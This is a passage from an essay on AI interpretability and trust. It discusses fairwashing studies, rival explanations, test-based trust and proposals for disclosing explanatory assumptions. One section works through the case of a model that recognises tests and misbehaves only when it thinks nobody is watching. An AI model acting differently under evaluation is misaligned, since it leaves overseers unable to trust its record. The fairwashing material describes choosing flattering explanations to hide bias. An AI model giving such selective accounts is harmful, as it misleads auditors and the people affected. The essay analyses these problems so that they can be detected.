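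The applicant doesn't need a unique mechanism to bring the claim. Two explanations with different implications about the model's components support the same complaint if group membership changed the outcome in both. But the applicant does need to know every important factor that could have changed the outcome, or at least have the right to ask about particular ones.

### Choosing the flattering explanation

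An organisation with something to hide can search for the explanation that makes it look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how easily this can work. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions,

unfairness = |*P*(favourable | man) − *P*(favourable | woman)|,

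which was 0.13 among the people whose predictions they set out to explain. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that would imitate the model while looking fairer. The search minimised

(1 − *β*) × error + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × length,

where error is the share of the model's predictions that the rules get wrong. Raising *β* makes the search care more about appearances, and raising *λ* makes the rules shorter.

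The researchers generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings. Among the lists that at least halved the unfairness, they chose the one that matched the model's predictions most often, at 90.8%. Its unfairness was only 0.058. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by importance placed gender second for the original model and last for the rules. On a second dataset, about reoffending, the best rules cut the gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080 but matched only 74.8% of predictions, a mismatch that a careful auditor should notice.

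Rules with a 90.8% match can still hide discrimination, because the 9.2% of people they get wrong can include the women with the most reason to complain. If the two groups were the same size, changing the result for 7.2% of the women, or 3.6% of all the people involved, would reduce the gap from 13 points to 5.8.

Explaining one decision at a time gave even more freedom in choosing the rules. The researchers took 2,634 women who had received unfavourable predictions in cases where the model treated men and women with similar records differently. For each woman, the search found rules that matched the model's result for her but gave favourable results to similar men and women at equal rates. None of these women could have discovered the bias by checking the explanation against her own case.

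Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that their rules fitted slightly less well on people outside the original group, which suggested that new complainants might expose the rules. But a later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations can also rationalise a model's subsequent decisions and transfer to other models. The researchers therefore expect detection to be difficult in practice.

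These explanations match only a model's outputs. Mechanistic explanations are harder to fake because they also have to predict what happens when researchers intervene on the internals. But several different explanations of the same model can still pass that test, and if only one company has access to the weights, it decides which explanations others see. Even honest researchers will tend to report reassuring explanations if they stop searching once they find one.

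### Trust without a mechanism

Aïvodji and colleagues' experiment also suggests a simpler protection. Anyone with the original model's decisions could have found the 13-point gap by counting, without an explanation. This is how people come to trust many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because patients improved and doctors could monitor the side effects. An employer trusts an accountant because of references, audits and the threat of prosecution, without needing to know how the accountant's brain works.

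This is a strong argument for ordinary uses of AI. If a model has translated a million business letters and customers have complained about few of them, the next customer has good grounds to rely on it. Accountability helps too, because a company that has to pay for its model's mistakes has a reason to prevent them.

A track record is much weaker evidence about situations unlike those in the record. The case for lithium is strong because new patients resemble earlier ones and the drug works the same way inside and outside a clinical trial. A model may meet new situations, and some models can often tell when they are being tested. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would misbehave whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. If it recognises every test, it will pass 500 tests whether or not it is dangerous, and the probability stays at 5%. If it instead has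 an independent 1% chance of failing to recognise each test, a dangerous model would pass all 500 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A clean record would then reduce the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.03%.

The same test record can therefore give strong grounds for trust or almost none, depending on whether the model recognised the tests. Looking inside the model can help settle whether it did, even without identifying a unique mechanism.

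Accountability also has limits, because it depends on somebody noticing the harm and on the company being able to make up for it. Fear of a lawsuit may lead a company to improve its credit model, but no court could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

### Judging a developer

A regulator has to judge both the developer and the model, because the developer usually produces the evidence. METR, for example, had doubts about evidence that Anthropic withheld from its public risk report. The regulator needs to know how the developer searched for explanations and whether outsiders could have found a more worrying one.

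The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers this would require. For systems under its supervision, the office can order companies to provide access and explanations, and it can appoint independent experts. Companies that reply with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face fines. A true but selective explanation might well count as incomplete, depending on what the office had asked for.

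Members of the public can't inspect a model themselves, so their trust in a developer has to depend on people who can. They need to know who inspected the model, what the inspectors could see, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing. A detailed account of the model's circuits would add little for most readers, and it might impress them for the wrong reasons.

### One explanation or several?

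The dispute over rival explanations is partly philosophical. Explanatory pluralism is the view that several explanations of the same thing can be legitimate because they serve different purposes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that philosophers should help interpretability researchers clarify their concepts and methods.

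Some of the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured fit pluralism well. Suppose a model computes the score

*y = 3a + b*

for an applicant with *a = 1* and *b = 10*. One common method scores each input by its gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as the input rises. It gives *a* a score of 3 and *b* a score of 1, so *a* matters more. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input. It gives 3 and 10, so *b* matters more. Neither is mistaken. The first answers a question about small changes from where the applicant is now, and the second splits up the total score. An applicant who can raise either input by one point should use the first.

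Under pluralism, an explanation is legitimate for a purpose, so whoever supplies it may not pick just any explanation. An applicant contesting a loan decision has a different purpose from a bank protecting its reputation. The bank's explanation about income is a correct answer if the applicant asks what they could do to get a loan, but a misleading one if they ask whether the bank discriminated against them. Pluralism also doesn't reconcile explanations that contradict each other about the same step of a computation.

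In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue for something closer to a single correct explanation. They hold that a network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call the ideal version of this the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. On this view, researchers who try to extract it can be right or wrong about it, and needn't settle for an explanation that merely fits the outputs.

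They distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, at every layer *i* and over some range of inputs *D*,

*sᵢ ≈ xᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the activations that the explanation implies and *xᵢ* is the model's actual activations. The fairer-looking rules in the census experiment are fairly faithful in the first sense. They aren't candidates for the second, because they say nothing about the model's intermediate steps.

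This useful distinction resembles the European court's demand for the procedure "actually applied", but a unique ur-explanation wouldn't give people a unique explanation to read. A complete copy of the network would match every activation but help nobody, so people need a shorter account. Several short accounts may be equally close to the full one. Two accounts can also imply the same activations but give them different meanings, as the alarm and gate accounts of refusal do on ordinary prompts. The definition covers only the inputs in *D*, so a perfect match there doesn't guarantee one on new inputs, where trust is hardest to justify.

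Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole project rests on "explanatory optimism", their name for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They also think interpretability researchers should accept a model's conclusion because of the content of its explanation, and not merely for outside reasons such as its track record. That seems right for scientists who want to learn from a model, but too strict for most users. If the case is ordinary, a patient can reasonably accept a diagnosis because the system is usually right.

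### What an explanation should disclose

Researchers seldom state what would have to be true for their explanation to be the right one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want to make stating this a condition of publication. Under their proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions behind the claim. They would then test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what happens to the paper's conclusions if the key assumptions are false.

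Their example is the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues that introduced the names benchmark and proposed a circuit for it in GPT-2. The paper would have had to state that the circuit included every pathway for the task, that patching didn't activate parallel circuits, and that the score it used captured the behaviour. Readers could then have seen at once why later work on dormant pathways and alternative circuits mattered.

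Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, and none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partly, and four didn't state them. Five papers treated a good test score as if it established the causal claim, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the two. The sample is small and hand-picked, and one person did the coding.

A larger check of 30 papers also found no section on assumptions, but this means little because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section. Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a test score in place of an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders. The audit is reasonable evidence that the practice is common in prominent work, but it can't reliably show how common.

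Lin and Liu expect the objection that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Their proposal also addresses researchers, who can usually repeat one another's experiments. Someone who offers an explanation to the public as grounds for trust should disclose more about the alternatives:

1. The decision that the explanation is meant to support, and the inputs it covers.
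2. How many explanations the developer considered, how it chose this one, and what share of the model's behaviour this one fails to reproduce.
3. The least favourable explanation that passed the same tests, and what people should do differently if it is true.
4. What result would show that the chosen explanation is wrong, and who outside the company has been able to look for it.

The third item matters most. For the census model, an honest company would state that it chose these rules from up to 600 lists because they looked fair, that the rules misstate 9.2% of the model's predictions, and that the model's own gap between men and women is more than twice as large as the gap in the rules. Attaching that statement to the rules would prevent anyone from using them for fairwashing.

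The developer of a chatbot that refuses to help with nerve agents would probably prefer to publish the gate account, on which the model refuses by default. The disclosure would also state that the alarm account fits the same tests, and whether anyone has tested the model on the new kinds of harm for which the two accounts imply different behavior.

A dishonest company could leave out the worst explanation or avoid looking for it, but an auditor with access to the model can search for it independently. For fairness, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues propose that the auditor measure how much unfairness varies across all the explanations that closely imitate a model. The company's choice of explanation makes little difference if that range is narrow, but if it is wide, a favourable explanation from the company is weak evidence that the model is fair.
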